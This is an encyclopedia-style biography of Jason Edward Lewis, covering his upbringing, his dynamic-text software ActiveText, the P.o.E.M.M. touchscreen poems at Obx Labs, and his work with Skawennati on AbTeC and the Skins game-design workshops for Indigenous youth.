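# Jason Edward Lewis: digital media artist and Concordia University professor

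## Who is Jason Edward Lewis, and what did he do before Concordia?

Jason Edward Lewis is a digital media theorist, poet and software designer. He is Professor of Computation Arts at Concordia University in Montreal, where he holds the University Research Chair in Computational Media and the Indigenous Future Imaginary. He founded Concordia's Obx Laboratory for Experimental Media (Obx Labs) and co-directs Abundant Intelligences, an international research programme that approaches artificial intelligence (AI) from Indigenous knowledge systems.

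Much of Lewis's work is research-creation, the Canadian academic term for research done partly by making art. Much of it also concerns dynamic text, in which software makes individual letters or words move, change or respond to a reader. Lewis joined Concordia in 2002 after working for several industrial research laboratories in the United States. By then he had already published an engineering paper on dynamic text and shown the same software as art.

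### Heritage and upbringing

Published profiles describe Lewis's heritage differently. The Walrus, a Canadian magazine, described him as of Cherokee, Hawaiian and Samoan descent in a May 2015 author biography. In September 2021 the anthropologist Casiana Pascariu profiled him in *Computation, Philosophy, and Indigenous Futures* for EPIC, a community of people who practise ethnography in industry. She wrote that his mother was Cherokee and his father Kanaka Maoli (a Hawaiian-language name for Native Hawaiians) and Samoan, and that a white family adopted him when he was six months old. She does not quote Lewis on his birth parents.

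Descriptions of Jason Edward Lewis's heritage differ. In the January 2022 podcast episode *Jason Edward Lewis on Indigenous Work in AI*, from The Good Robot, the host Eleanor Drage introduced him as Cherokee, Hawaiian and Samoan. Lewis called himself "a Hawaiian, a kānaka maoli person" in the episode, and said he was only beginning to learn what belonging to his own community means. Two biographies, both titled *Jason Edward Lewis*, describe him as Hawaiian and Samoan. One is a 2023 biography from the festival transmediale, and the other is an undated speaker's biography from the Initiative for Indigenous Futures, a research partnership that Lewis directed.

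Lewis grew up in Downieville, a small town in the mountains of Northern California. Pascariu describes his childhood as happy and his family as poor. He lived in a tent for a year and went even longer without indoor plumbing, electricity, a telephone or television. Nobody in the family had gone to college. He told her that he was "the only brown person in my entire extended family", though neither his relatives nor the town made him feel that he did not belong. He had no connection to his Indigenous identity in those years and gave it little thought. Lewis links this background to his present job, because Indigenous students from rural, low-income families come to him wondering whether to stay at university, and he was once in their position.

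Lewis's high school class had 16 students. A new principal, Ed Changus, had resolved to send half of them to college, and a teacher, Dee Williams, took Lewis to see Stanford University. He liked the campus. Several leading universities admitted him, and he chose Stanford partly to stay near his mother, who was single.

### Stanford and Berlin

Lewis first learned something about being Indigenous at Stanford, where a student group, the Stanford American Indian Organization, "adopted" him, in his word. He was unhappy in the wider university, which Pascariu attributes to the gap between Lewis's social and economic background and that of the people around him. At the end of his second year, he decided to quit.

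Jim Larimore, the assistant dean of students responsible for the American Indian Program, asked Lewis what would keep him at Stanford. The answer was Berlin, where the university ran a satellite campus. Lewis arrived in January and stayed well beyond the first semester, taking an internship at a local television company and then a fellowship at the Freie Universität. Pascariu gives no year, but she places the campus in West Germany, which would mean he arrived by January 1990. In Berlin he discovered philosophy and enjoyed building complicated conceptual arguments. He says he also learned there to move between social worlds, such as country and city life or poverty and wealth.

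He went back to Stanford and finished a B.S. in Symbolic Systems, with a concentration in cognitive science, and a B.A. in German Studies, with a concentration in philosophy. Symbolic Systems combines computer science with the study of the mind. Lewis maintains that the two subjects share the problem of interpretation, or how one party comes to understand another. In philosophy the parties are two people, or a reader and a text, while in software design one of them is a machine, or an absent engineer whose assumptions are built into it.

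Lewis remained interested in German thought after his training, although he later grew less sure of its uses. In *Jason Edward Lewis*, an interview for the magazine *Luma Quarterly*, Rebecca Smyth (2016) asked him about mixing European theory with Indigenous thought. He called himself "a German studies person" and said he loved seeing Hegel brought into such work. In the same answer, he wondered whether Indigenous communities found it useful.

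### The Institute for Research on Learning

The double degree led to a Carnegie Foundation fellowship at the Institute for Research on Learning (IRL), a laboratory that studied how to make computing and the internet accessible to people outside the technology industry. The fellowship was for emerging researchers from minority groups, who were expected to be doctoral students. The other three fellows were African American PhD candidates. Lewis got in because Terry Winograd, the artificial intelligence pioneer who was his undergraduate adviser, persuaded the institute to make an exception. Lewis told Pascariu that this was one of several strokes of luck in his career.

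IRL employed anthropologists, sociologists, linguists, electrical engineers, designers and computer scientists. Once a week the group watched a five-minute video, and each person explained what it showed from the perspective of their discipline. Lewis's job was to build computational prototypes and design interfaces, but the meetings also taught him how to watch people closely as they use machines, and how much trained observers can differ over the same video. A later biography lists interaction analysis, the close study of recorded behaviour, among his research interests.

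Although the staff was mostly white, Lewis remembers the institute as a healthy and creative place, and he did not feel the alienation there that he had felt as a student.

### Interval Research and the Royal College of Art

Lewis's next known project was closely related to IRL's methods. It was at Interval Research, a laboratory and technology incubator in Palo Alto founded by David Liddle, who had worked at the Xerox PARC research centre, and Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. Brenda Laurel, a pioneer of human-computer interaction, was running a study there of how girls like to play, and her project had recorded hundreds of interviews. She hired Lewis to build a tool that let researchers review, annotate and compare the recordings. Pascariu dates this work to 1994.

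A tool that lets researchers mark a passage of video and set it beside others is one way to study several hundred interviews as closely as a group could discuss five minutes of footage around a table. Pascariu writes that the job deepened Lewis's sense of how computational tools shape behaviour, and with it cultural practices such as gender roles. Lewis thinks a core weakness of engineers' education is that it lets them assume they can imagine what an experience will be like for someone else. He said philosophy had given him a language for uncovering the assumptions people build into technology.

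Lewis also took an M.Phil. in Design at the Royal College of Art in London, but his published biographies give neither its date nor a thesis subject. The best clue to the date is in Scott Rettberg's (2013) *1994-96 Word Nozzle (digital materiality) (Interview with Jason Lewis)*, a catalogue entry for a filmed interview, which includes a summary credited to the poet David Jhave Johnston. According to the summary, Lewis began programming experimental text interfaces and software for language-based art installations at the college, and later made a text animation engine called It's Alive at Interval. The summary dates the London work to the late 1990s, but the entry's title dates Word Nozzle to 1994-96. The earlier dates are more likely because they refer to a named piece and leave time for his later work at Interval.

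These dates place Lewis at Interval both before and after his time in London, with the interview tool in 1994 and It's Alive after his degree. He may have worked there twice, or one of the dates may be imprecise. Neither account gives the dates of his employment.

### ActiveText

The software Lewis began writing in the late 1990s responded to a limitation of ordinary digital type. Lewis and Bruno Nadeau, a colleague at Obx Labs, explain in *Writing with Complex Type* (2009) that common font formats such as TrueType and OpenType descend from PostScript, a 1980s technology designed to carry type faithfully from screen to paper. These fonts store each character as an outline of connected lines and curves, along with instructions for placing the outlines on a flat surface. The kerning table of a TrueType font, for example, lists pairs of letters and the number of units to shift the second letter,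 horizontally or vertically, when the two are adjacent. These instructions suit a printed page, which doesn't change, but they make almost no provision for letters that bend or drift while someone reads them, or that react to touch.

Lewis kept the standard fonts and added a layer of software on top, made up of behaviours he called SoftTypes. A SoftType took the outlines of the letters and controlled how they looked on the screen from moment to moment and how they responded to the reader. Authors didn't need to program. They typed their text and chose a behaviour from a menu, much as they would change the font or make a word bold. They could also combine a few simple behaviours into a composite of any complexity. An illustration from It's Alive shows the word "Pull" with its letters stretched out of shape by SoftTypes.

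Lewis and Alex Weyers formally published the work in November 1999 as a ten-page paper, *ActiveText: a method for creating dynamic and interactive texts*, at UIST, the annual symposium on user interface software and technology, held that year in Asheville, North Carolina. The paper addressed a poet's problem, while the rest of the programme was mostly about scrolling, pointing devices, pen input and similar interface engineering topics. Lewis and Nadeau cite it as the reference for both SoftTypes and ActiveText, which suggests that the names belong to a single line of work. They describe ActiveText's letterforms as able to respond to the reader's actions, to other letters and to other media in the same display.

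Lewis's approach differed from other attempts around that time to make digital type less fixed. A decade earlier, Erik van Blokland and Just van Rossum had made Beowolf, a typeface that used a neglected variant of PostScript to draw each letter with slight random variations every time. Lucas de Groot's Move me, of 1994, could be animated by dragging sliders in font-design software, but a writer could not compose with the moving letters. Peter Cho, working at the MIT Media Lab in the same years as Lewis, abandoned PostScript and wrote a separate computational model for each typeface. Lewis's system allowed less freedom than Cho's because it still depended on outlines designed for print, but it let authors animate fonts they already had.

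Animated text also disrupts ordinary reading because the animation controls the pace and order in which a person reads, according to MeatballWiki, a collaborative website that lists the ActiveText paper among its references on moving type. This would be a defect in a manual, but it may be intentional in a poem, and Lewis used the technique mainly in poetry.

Lewis and Nadeau call ActiveText's software architecture a dead end, along with a similar engine that Johnny Lee, Jodi Forlizzi and Scott Hudson published in 2002. Both systems worked with standard fonts, but neither could easily be integrated into the word processors and visual-effects programs people already used, so writers who wanted the effects had to leave their usual tools. Lewis and Nadeau were arguing for a new font format when they wrote this, and the failure of the older approach helped their case, but Lewis was also criticizing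 his own work.

### Arts Alliance Laboratory

In 1999 Lewis founded Arts Alliance Laboratory, a San Francisco studio for artist-led technology research, which he directed for three years. Arts Alliance, a London venture capital firm that invested in internet companies, funded it. ISEA Archives' *Institutional Presentation Statement* for ISEA2000, an international symposium on electronic art, describes the laboratory as an experiment in whether "high art and high finance" could learn from each other and prosper together. The commercial reasoning was that, as technology advanced, a product's success would depend mainly on what it was like to use, and artists experimenting with digital media might discover things that were useful as well as compelling.

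The Initiative for Indigenous Futures' *Jason Edward Lewis* team page lists the laboratory's own research programme, its residencies and a lecture series. The residencies brought artists from around the world to San Francisco to develop projects that depended on technology. In the lectures, digital media artists presented unfinished work to commentators from several disciplines. This format clearly resembled the weekly video meetings at IRL, with an artwork in place of the clip. The page also describes the laboratory as acclaimed and the lectures as groundbreaking, but this is the language of a professional biography, and it names no reviewer or prize.

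ActiveText became the laboratory's best-documented project. The 1999 paper was an engineering publication. ISEA Archives' *The Active Text Project*, a presentation from 2000, places the work in the history of art, beginning with the concrete poets of the 1960s, for whom the look of a poem on the page was part of its meaning, and the Dada and Futurist writers before them. The laboratory's staff called themselves concrete poets of a new century. Their software let a user set single letters, words or whole passages in motion, pull them apart, blow them up and put them together again. They used it to write digital poems, make playful web pages and perform in dance clubs.

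The performance version was called Text Organ. Its user sat at a MIDI keyboard, a piano-style controller that connects to a computer, and either entered text directly or chose prepared texts to stream onto the screen. According to Ars Electronica, the digital art festival in Linz, Austria, a player could quickly build a dense collage of found writing and poetry made for the occasion.

Ars Electronica also gave the project a prize in 2000, but its archive is inconsistent about which one. The project's entry, Ars Electronica's *Active Text Project* (2000), lists an Honorary Mention in Interactive Art for Lewis and Weyers, while the caption to a photograph of Text Organ lists the higher Award of Distinction. The Honorary Mention is almost certainly right, since Lewis's later biographies list two honourable mentions from the festival and no Award of Distinction.

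By the end of 2000, the same body of software had appeared in the proceedings of an engineering conference and on the honours list of an art festival. Canadian universities call this combination of research and art "research-creation", though Lewis was then working for a venture capital firm in California.

### Dating the early career

Lewis also worked at US West Advanced Technologies, the research arm of an American regional telephone company. Biographies group this job with those at IRL and Interval as work in computational media technology. They don't describe what he made at US West or give dates, and they list the three employers in varying order, so the lists don't show which job came first. The order of his other work in this period is known, with some gaps.

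| Date | Event | Basis for the date |
|---|---|---|
| January 1990 or earlier | Arrives in Berlin as a Stanford student | Inferred from "West Germany" in Pascariu |
| Before Interval; no year given | Carnegie fellowship at IRL | Pascariu |
| 1994 | Interview tool for Brenda Laurel at Interval | Pascariu |
| Probably 1994–96 | Word Nozzle, during studies at the Royal College of Art | Rettberg |
| Late 1990s | SoftTypes and It's Alive | Lewis and Nadeau; Rettberg |
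| 1999 | Founds Arts Alliance Laboratory | Initiative for Indigenous Futures |
| November 1999 | ActiveText paper | UIST |
| 2000 | Active Text Project at ISEA2000 and Prix Ars Electronica | ISEA Archives; Ars Electronica |
| 2002 | Joins Concordia | Devroye, introduced below |

Two old biographies give different figures for how long Lewis worked in industry before he became an academic. The Initiative for Indigenous Futures team page puts it at "over fifteen years". Its text still calls him an assistant professor, under a heading with his present titles, so it dates from early in his time at Concordia. In *Jason E. Lewis*, a page in an online guide to type design, the computer scientist Luc Devroye quotes another biography from the same stage of Lewis's career, which gives ten years. Devroye also gives 2002 as the year Lewis came to Concordia.

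Ten years fits better with Lewis's own estimate. More than fifteen years in industry before 2002 would mean he started in 1987 or earlier, but he told Smyth in January 2016 that he had been working in new media for "say 25 years", which suggests he started in about 1991. By that count, he had spent some eleven years in laboratories and at art school when he moved to Montreal.

In the same interview, Lewis said he had been involved with Indigenous new media for about fifteen years, or since roughly 2001. He had already met Indigenous colleagues in the 1990s, when he was a regular guest at the Banff Centre for the Arts in Alberta. The laboratories had brought together people from different disciplines but not from different cultures, and he made these contacts outside them. At Banff he also met Skawennati, the Mohawk artist who became his wife and collaborator.

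## What has he made at the Obx Laboratory for Experimental Media?

At Obx Labs, Lewis has made software for writing with moving letters and, with a team, a cycle of eight touchscreen poems. The poems won the first Robert Coover Award from the Electronic Literature Organization (ELO), an association for literature that depends on a computer. Both projects continue the dynamic-text research he began before moving to Montreal.

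### Concordia and the laboratory

According to Devroye, Lewis began directing Obx Labs in 2002, the year he joined Concordia. Lewis probably founded the lab on arrival or soon after, though Johnston's summary in Rettberg's catalogue dates the founding only to "the early 21st century".

He appears to have started as an assistant professor. The old biography that Devroye quotes lists him at that rank in the Computation Arts programme, where he taught Interactive Media and Advanced Topics in Computational Media. Equally old text on the Initiative for Indigenous Futures team page places him in the Department of Design Art. Lewis was an associate professor by 2012, according to the artist's page for that year's ELO Media Art Show, and a biography from the publisher IGI Global, from around 2014, also calls him programme director. He was still an associate professor in June 2014, when the ELO announced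 the Coover Award. A biography accompanying the poems in a 2016 ELO anthology calls him a professor and research chair, so he was probably promoted between those dates. His department is now Design and Computation Arts, according to Education News Canada's *Design and Computation Arts prof Jason Edward Lewis wins SSHRC Impact Award* (2025).

According to Lewis's biographies from his years as associate professor, the lab's main work is developing new ways of creating and reading digital text, creative uses of mobile devices, and interfaces for live performance, and building virtual environments in which Aboriginal communities can preserve and interpret their histories. In a more playful statement in ELMCIP's *Obx Labs*, an entry in a database of electronic literature, the lab declares an interest in "living letterforms, massively multi-contributor texts and time-travelling provocateurs". Its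 stated goal is to give other people the inspiration and means to experiment, which helps explain why it released its software as well as its art.

### Mr. Softie and NextText

Lewis developed Mr. Softie, an application for shaping text by hand, with Bruno Nadeau. NextText is a code library for programmers. ISTC's *Bruno Nadeau*, a profile on a University of California, Irvine site, describes Nadeau as an interaction designer and a research associate at Obx Labs.

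A writer using Mr. Softie can change a whole letter, one of the contours that form its outline, or a single point on a contour. *Typographic Animation Software*, a 2010 post on the poet Jim Andrews's website, Vispo, praised the range of stills and videos people had made with it. The program was free but ran only on Windows. Lewis commented on the post in May 2010 that a Mac version should be ready by the end of June.

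NextText began as a library for the programming language Java. The lab then adapted it for Processing, a programming environment popular with artists, and simplified the commands so that a few lines of code could produce animated text. Experienced programmers could still use everything in the Java version.

Both tools descend from ActiveText, and Mr. Softie still applied behaviours to ordinary fonts. Like It's Alive, the first major ActiveText program, it let writers see each change as they made it. It's Alive, which Ars Electronica's archive describes as a cross between a text editor and animation software, did this by replacing a pull-down menu with continuous controls. In 2008, the lab invited Johnston to make work with Mr. Softie and criticize it. He told Lewis and Nadeau that he valued the "fluid, intuitive, sculptural way that text can be manipulated in real-time".

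One of the pieces he made with the program, *Stand Under*, opens as a distorted tower of text in which parts of the word "understand" crush the rest of the poem. The other words then push back, and the text wobbles until those words take up a normal amount of space. Lewis and Nadeau had made their own series, *SoftSketches*, in 2006. For *History*, a poem about how the past flattens as it recedes, they altered the letters until only layers of abstract shapes remained.

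Mr. Softie also inherited ActiveText's dependence on outlines designed for print. Converting them into a more flexible form slowed the computer once a reader interacted with more than several letters at a time, and the altered outlines sometimes overlapped or broke. In response, Lewis and Nadeau proposed a format called ComplexType. Each font would contain general information and a character map, and its designer could add modules for three-dimensional shape, movement or response to the reader. Software would check which modules a font had and offer them to the writer.

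Lewis and Nadeau also argued that writers had to help design the format, because designers and computer scientists had led most earlier experiments. Three years of the NextText project had convinced them that a text's writing would be as rich as its movement only if the author planned the interaction while writing. The touchscreen poems tested this idea over a long period.

### The P.o.E.M.M. cycle

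P.o.E.M.M. stands for Poetry (or Poems) for Excitable [Mobile] Media. In *P.o.E.M.M. = Poems for Excitable Mobile Media*, a blog post announcing the first app, Lewis (2010) described the series as research-creation into how to write poetry for touch. He wanted movement and interaction to be part of the composition from the start.

The cycle's collective title, *Vital to the General Public Welfare*, comes from a 1964 Louisiana court case over the racial classification of an adopted child, in which the judge said that identifying the child's race correctly was vital to the general public welfare. In a statement published with ELO's *Announcing winners of 1st Coover & Hayles Awards!* (2014), Lewis connected the case to his own adoption three years later. He had come to read the judge's claim as a metaphor for the many exclusions a society treats as essential and later regards as accidental.

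Several of the poems are about being mistaken for someone else or having to account for oneself. *Smooth Second Bastard* is about the difference between the questions "where ya from" and "are you from around here?" Others are less direct. *The Great Migration* is about the excitement of setting out for the unknown, and *Buzz Aldrin Doesn't Know Any Better* is a conversation with a figure called Pretty Jesus about the contents of a San Francisco pawnshop window.

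Lewis planned ten works and finished eight, publishing the last app in January 2014. Each work has versions for a large touchscreen, a tablet and a phone. Printed images were also planned for each work, and in the end they accompanied five of the exhibition pieces. The lab wrote the exhibition versions in Java for Windows and the apps in Objective-C for Apple's iOS. Lewis also used the mobile versions in live performances.

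His publishing plan was equally ambitious. An exhibition page, written when the cycle still had ten works, describes five stages for every app. Each app would first carry a poem by Lewis, then new texts by invited writers. In the third stage, readers would be able to type their own text or bring in a Twitter or news feed, and in the fourth they would be able to share the results. Finally, the lab would release the code as open source. The first app reached at least the third stage, since readers could enter their own texts.

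### One poem, from installation to app

*What They Speak When They Speak to Me* opened the series. Lewis wrote it while travelling, and describes it as a poem about mistaken identity and the difficulty of communicating "without much of a common language". In a short critical entry on the work, Leonardo Flores (2012) dates the original, an installation for large touchscreens, to 2007. The mobile version, *Speak*, went on sale in December 2010 at $0.99 and was free by May 2012.

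The reader first sees a cloud of drifting letters, each hovering near its place in the poem. Dragging a finger across the screen pulls out a line of verse. The letters line up along the finger's path, beginning at the point in the sentence where the reader touched it, and fade back into the cloud when the finger lifts. A touch in the middle of a sentence produces only part of a line and sometimes only part of a word. Flores compares this to catching snippets of sense in speech in other languages. To read the poem more systematically, he suggests making a small loop with a finger after each line to gather the letters in one place and clear the rest of the screen.

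The letters appear backwards if the reader pulls one way, and flip into readable English when the finger changes direction. Lewis wrote that during testing most right-handed people pulled the "wrong" way first, and the team discussed redesigning the interaction. Then a colleague tried it and asked what language the text was in. Lewis decided that the mistake suited the poem and left the interaction unchanged.

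Moving the poem to smaller screens meant rewriting it as well as shrinking it. In late 2010 the team was preparing versions for the iPhone, the iPad and a 50-inch touchscreen on show at Quebec's national library in Montreal. The wording varied slightly between versions, and the line breaks varied a lot. The lab also had a version for web browsers, but Lewis showed it only as supporting material for grant applications. He thought the gestures felt "brittle" with a mouse, and that a browser did not hold the reader's attention the way an installation or an app did.

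In the second poem in the series, the words are invisible until the reader touches one, which turns the whole line purple, and a word in a softer shade then follows the finger. I ♥ E-Poetry, the site that Flores writes for, compares the poem's constellations of words to concrete poetry. The lines are connected more by their position on the screen than by logical sequence, but they still create the voice of a character whose chatter the reader can barely control.

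### Who made the poems

Sources describe Nadeau's role differently. I ♥ E-Poetry's *Speak Poems* calls *What They Speak* "Lewis & Nadeau's original touchscreen poem" and credits both men with the authoring system behind the app. An exhibition catalogue reproduced on WBS's wiki page *P.o.E.M.M* credits the poem to Lewis alone and the interface to both. The catalogue's credits fit better with Lewis's descriptions of the text as drawn from his travels. But the interface supplies much of this poem's meaning, so Nadeau's part was substantial and went beyond carrying out a finished design.

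TAG's project listing also credits Christian Gratton, Chris Drogaris, Amanda Hui, Brian Li, Charles-Antoine Dupont and Johnston for the whole cycle, without specifying each person's role.

Andrews, Johnston, J.R. Carpenter and Aya Karpinska wrote new texts for *Speak* as guest poets. They could change little besides the font and the lines. Andrews gave the poem its own voice, which comments on the interface, and Karpinska wrote about the slips that come from speaking several languages. Like Lewis, all four chose speech as a theme. According to I ♥ E-Poetry, this helped map what the system could express, and it was good to open such laborious software to other writers.

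### Critics and awards

In the first published responses to *Speak*, Andrews, who had seen only a video and photographs, found the piece engaging but could not tell how it was about mistaken identity. Christine Wilks, a digital writer who had used the app, enjoyed holding sentences "between sense and non[-]sense" but doubted that she would have recognized the theme without reading the introduction. She also thought the semicolons and full stops belonged in a printed poem and were distracting in one that moves.

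Lewis largely agreed. He admitted that the work might not give the reader enough, and that making a reader work is very close to "poorly designed interaction". He still didn't want a poem that readers could finish by following steps, as if solving a game. He conceded the point about punctuation entirely, since the reader's hand now set much of the rhythm, and promised an update.

Later assessments were warmer. The editors of the 2016 ELO anthology admired how the words follow a finger, appear under pressure or scatter to avoid contact, depending on the story. They called the result an "embodied performance between reader and text".

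| Year | Awarding body | Award | Work honoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Prix Ars Electronica | Honorary Mention, Interactive Art | The Active Text Project, with Alex Weyers |
| 2012 | ELO | Jury's Choice | Lewis's submissions to the ELO Media Art Show |
| 2014 | ELO | Robert Coover Award | *Vital to the General Public Welfare* (the P.o.E.M.M. cycle) |
| 2018 | Prix Ars Electronica | Honourable Mention, Digital Communities | Aboriginal Territories in Cyberspace |

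The first Ars Electronica mention was for work that predates Lewis's time at Concordia. *AbTeC Electronica* (Smith-Dokkie, 2018) reports that the second went to the Indigenous research network he founded with Skawennati. Neither was for the touchscreen poems, but the 2012 ELO show included *What They Speak* and the three other poems described above.

The Coover Award, worth $1,000, drew 18 submissions in its first year. One juror placed the poems "at the cutting edge of electronic literature", and another called them "serious poetry". The submission form asked entrants to explain their work's impact on the field, but Lewis declined, writing that this was a job for critics and historians.

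The field is small, however, and its members often know one another's work closely. Wilks sat on the four-person Coover jury, and Andrews and Johnston had both written for the first app. The praise is informed, but most of it comes from practitioners and specialists in electronic literature, so it is little evidence of how ordinary readers responded to the poems.

Lewis had a solo exhibition, *His Blood in Search of a Face*, at the PHI Centre in Montreal in May and June 2015. The art foundation DHC/ART mounted it, according to a caption in Pascariu's profile. The caption doesn't list the works, so it doesn't show how much of the exhibition came from the cycle.

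### What survives of the poems

It is unclear whether the eight apps still run on current phones and tablets. The NEXT's *The P.o.E.M.M. Cycle (Poetry For Excitable [Mobile] Media)*, an entry in the ELO's archive, lists a web copy of the 2016 anthology that includes the cycle, but this does not establish that the archive holds working apps. Lewis documented the exhibition versions on video and published the texts and images as a book. In *PoEMM The Album*, he calls the printed words "only the scaffolding upon which the full work is built" and advises readers to download the apps, or watch the videos for an approximation.

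## What has he built for Indigenous artists and researchers, and with whom?

Lewis has done most of his work for Indigenous artists and researchers with Skawennati, a Mohawk artist from Kahnawake, a First Nation near Montreal. In 2005 they founded Aboriginal Territories in Cyberspace (AbTeC), a research network that helps Indigenous people make digital media. AbTeC teaches young people to turn their communities' stories into video games. It also runs the Initiative for Indigenous Futures (IIF), which received $2.5 million from the Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council (SSHRC), a Canadian federal funder.

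### Skawennati and the Banff circle

On his visits to the Banff Centre in the 1990s, Lewis spoke and led workshops for its New Media Institute and its Aboriginal Arts program. He told Pascariu that he met the first wave of Indigenous digital media artists in Canada there, including Archer Pechawis, Cheryl L'Hirondelle, Melanie Printup Hope, Âhasiw Maskêgon-Iskwêw and Skawennati. *Twenty Years of Aboriginal Territories in Cyberspace*, art historian Mikhel Proulx's 2017 essay for a retrospective at Concordia, implies that Lewis and Skawennati met in about 1999 or 2000.

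By then Skawennati had been running CyberPowWow, an online gallery and chat space, since April 1997. Visitors chose an avatar with an Indigenous body and moved through illustrated chat rooms that held art, stories and essays. Few Indigenous people owned a computer and modem, so art spaces across Canada held two-day launches with food and drink, where gallery assistants showed visitors around the site. CyberPowWow commissioned work from dozens of artists, including Lewis, and held its fourth and last exhibition in 2004. Pechawis recalled that the group saw the internet as "a new territory, one that we could help shape from its inception".

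AbTeC therefore grew out of a project that Skawennati had started before she met Lewis. She is best known for machinima (films shot inside a virtual world). Her nine-part series *TimeTraveller™* uses science fiction to revisit events such as the 1990 Oka Crisis, an armed standoff over Mohawk land. The critic Lana Lopesi, in *Indigenous Futurisms New Media and Contemporary Assertions of Indigeneity*, calls her "perhaps one of the most influential artists working with new media". The National Gallery of Canada exhibited her work in 2025.

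### Aboriginal Territories in Cyberspace

Lewis and Skawennati explained their reasons for AbTeC in a 2005 essay. They wrote that colonisation had taught Aboriginal peoples the danger of seeing any place as *terra nullius*, land that belongs to nobody. Cyberspace was not empty either, because its designers had built it with a particular logic and for particular purposes. Indigenous people who wanted a place in web pages, games and virtual worlds would have to help build them.

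The founders end the essay by inviting other communities to visit them "out where we are filling in the blank spaces". This sounds rather like the settler language they had just warned against, although by "blank" they probably meant lacking Indigenous people rather than unowned. They reused the phrase as the title of the 2017 retrospective.

In 2008 the couple bought land in Second Life, an online world whose users build its contents, and named it AbTeC Island. Proulx describes a historical Iroquois village, the Aztec capital Tenochtitlan, Alcatraz and several futuristic cities there, all open to the public. The network has used the island as a classroom, a gallery and a film set.

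AbTeC controls what is on the island, but a private company runs Second Life. Lewis told Smyth that young people should first become producers of media as well as consumers, then technologists who build their own tools, and finally people who can build infrastructure. By that scale, the island mostly belongs to the first stage, producing media. Lewis regards technology as a neglected part of self-determination, which people usually discuss in terms of law, government and land.

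### Inside a Skins workshop

AbTeC's longest-running programme is the Skins Workshops on Aboriginal Storytelling and Video Game Design. The name comes from "skinning", or changing how a game character looks, according to *Indigenous peoples are decolonizing virtual worlds* in Buffalo's Fire.

The first workshop ran through the 2008–09 school year at Kahnawake Survival School, where ten Mohawk students took it as part of Owisokon Lahache's senior art course. According to *Skins 1.0* (Lameman, Lewis and Skawennati Fragnito, 2010), the AbTeC team came for two hours every ten days and for two full days once a month. Lahache, a respected artist in Kahnawake, gave up a Saturday every month and learned all the software herself.

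The students began by playing games, watching films by Aboriginal filmmakers and listening to stories. Lahache, visitors from the community and the students discussed where each story came from, how it had changed and whether it might make a good game. In the second month the class started building in Second Life. They then moved to Blender, a 3D modelling program, and the editor for the commercial game *Unreal Tournament III*. In the third month they began designing their own game. Each student took a job such as designer, artist or programmer, while Lewis, Skawennati and Lahache acted as producers.

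The students made *Otsì:! Rise of the Kanien'kehá:ka Legends*, in which the player is an Iroquois hunter trying to save his village from a monster called the Flying Head. The hunter starts outside another village that the monster has already destroyed. On the way home he meets creatures from other Mohawk stories, some helpful and some not, and he needs the information they give him to win the final fight. The students designed several levels but had time to build only the last. *Otsì:!* won Best New Media in 2010 at imagineNATIVE, an Indigenous film and media festival in Toronto.

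The organisers had begun planning two years earlier and worried from the start about which stories, if any, belonged in a video game. The students' choice of a first-person shooter made the question harder. Lameman and colleagues admit that it was nearly impossible to establish who had the authority to decide. They relied on Lahache, Skawennati, guest lecturers from other Aboriginal communities and the students, and concluded that each new story would need the same scrutiny.

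Building a game takes so long that they had to teach all four parts of the course (play, storytelling, game design and technical skills) at once, and they thought the workload was probably too heavy from the third month to the sixth. A few students participated less towards the end of the year, but a core group of six stayed fully involved.

Later workshops were shorter and more intensive, and the last two took place in Hawaii.

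| Workshop | Date and place | Game | Festival recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skins 1.0 | 2008–09, Kahnawake | *Otsì:! Rise of the Kanien'kehá:ka Legends* | Best New Media, imagineNATIVE 2010 |
| Skins 2.0 | July 2011, Concordia | *The Adventure of Skahiòn:hati: Legend of the Stone Giants* | None listed |
| Skins 3.0 | March–July 2012, Concordia | *Skahiòn:hati: Rise of the Kanien'kehá:ka Legends* | Best New Media, imagineNATIVE 2013 |
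| Skins 4.0 | May–June 2013, Concordia | *Ienién:te and the Peacemaker's Wampum* | Nominated, imagineNATIVE 2015 |
| Skins 5.0 | July–August 2017, Honolulu | *He Au Hou* | Nominated, imagineNATIVE 2018 |
| Skins 6.0 | July 2018, Honolulu | *Wao Kanaka* | Nominated, imagineNATIVE and IndieCade 2019 |

The Initiative for Indigenous Futures' page *Skins Video Game Workshop* describes a standard format of a storytelling evening followed by three weeks of nine-to-five days. It also advertises 200 hours of work, but three weeks of weekdays on that schedule comes to about 120. The higher figure would fit a five-week course, the longest that AbTeC lists elsewhere.

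The page also lists 22 smaller workshops and courses, 20 of them between 2020 and 2024. Most lasted a few hours or days and used simpler tools, such as Twine for branching stories and Bitsy for small pixel-art games. They reached students in Yellowknife, the Cree community of Nemaska in Quebec, and Utsjoki in Finland, where AbTeC taught at a game-making event for the Sámi, the Indigenous people of northern Scandinavia. Lewis is named as an instructor only once, for a 2016 programming course at Kahnawake Survival School, so other people now do most of the teaching.

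### The future imaginary

Lewis's main theoretical contribution to this work is the future imaginary. He presented the idea in a 2013 TEDx talk in Montreal and developed it in several essays. In *A Brief (Media) History of the Indigenous Future* (2016), he uses the term for the ways people imagine the futures of their societies. He took the idea from the philosopher Charles Taylor, whose "social imaginary" is a people's shared sense of how their society works, held in images, stories and legends. The future imaginary is the part of that shared sense that concerns the society's future.

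In *The Future Is Indigenous*, Lewis and Skawennati (2018) recall loving science fiction as teenagers, then noticing that its futures contained almost no Native people. They took this to mean that the writers imagining the future and the engineers building it had left no room for them. Decades later, the Indigenous young people they worked with still felt that the dominant culture saw no future for them. If people act on the futures they can imagine, imagining new ones gives a community more to aim for. Lewis wrote in the 2016 essay that the Skins workshops gave young people the tools to build the future and strengthened their belief that they would have a place in it.

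Lewis and Skawennati also connect this absence to high rates of school dropout, imprisonment and suicide among First Nations, citing academic research and their own conversations with young people. This is the weakest step in the argument, because all three problems have many causes and conversations cannot isolate the effect of missing images. The more modest claim, that young people notice when they are missing from a culture's images of the future, doesn't depend on it.

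Lewis also thinks the mainstream needs new visions. He told Smyth that popular culture had been repeating mid-20th-century science fiction and had exhausted it. In a later chapter, *Overclock Imagination*, Lewis sorts the methods of Indigenous film and digital media makers into five kinds: showing a future directly, hybridizing the present, changing the past, helping shape infrastructure and criticizing the project itself. Only the first requires depicting the future, so a film about history or a new piece of software can contribute as much as science fiction.

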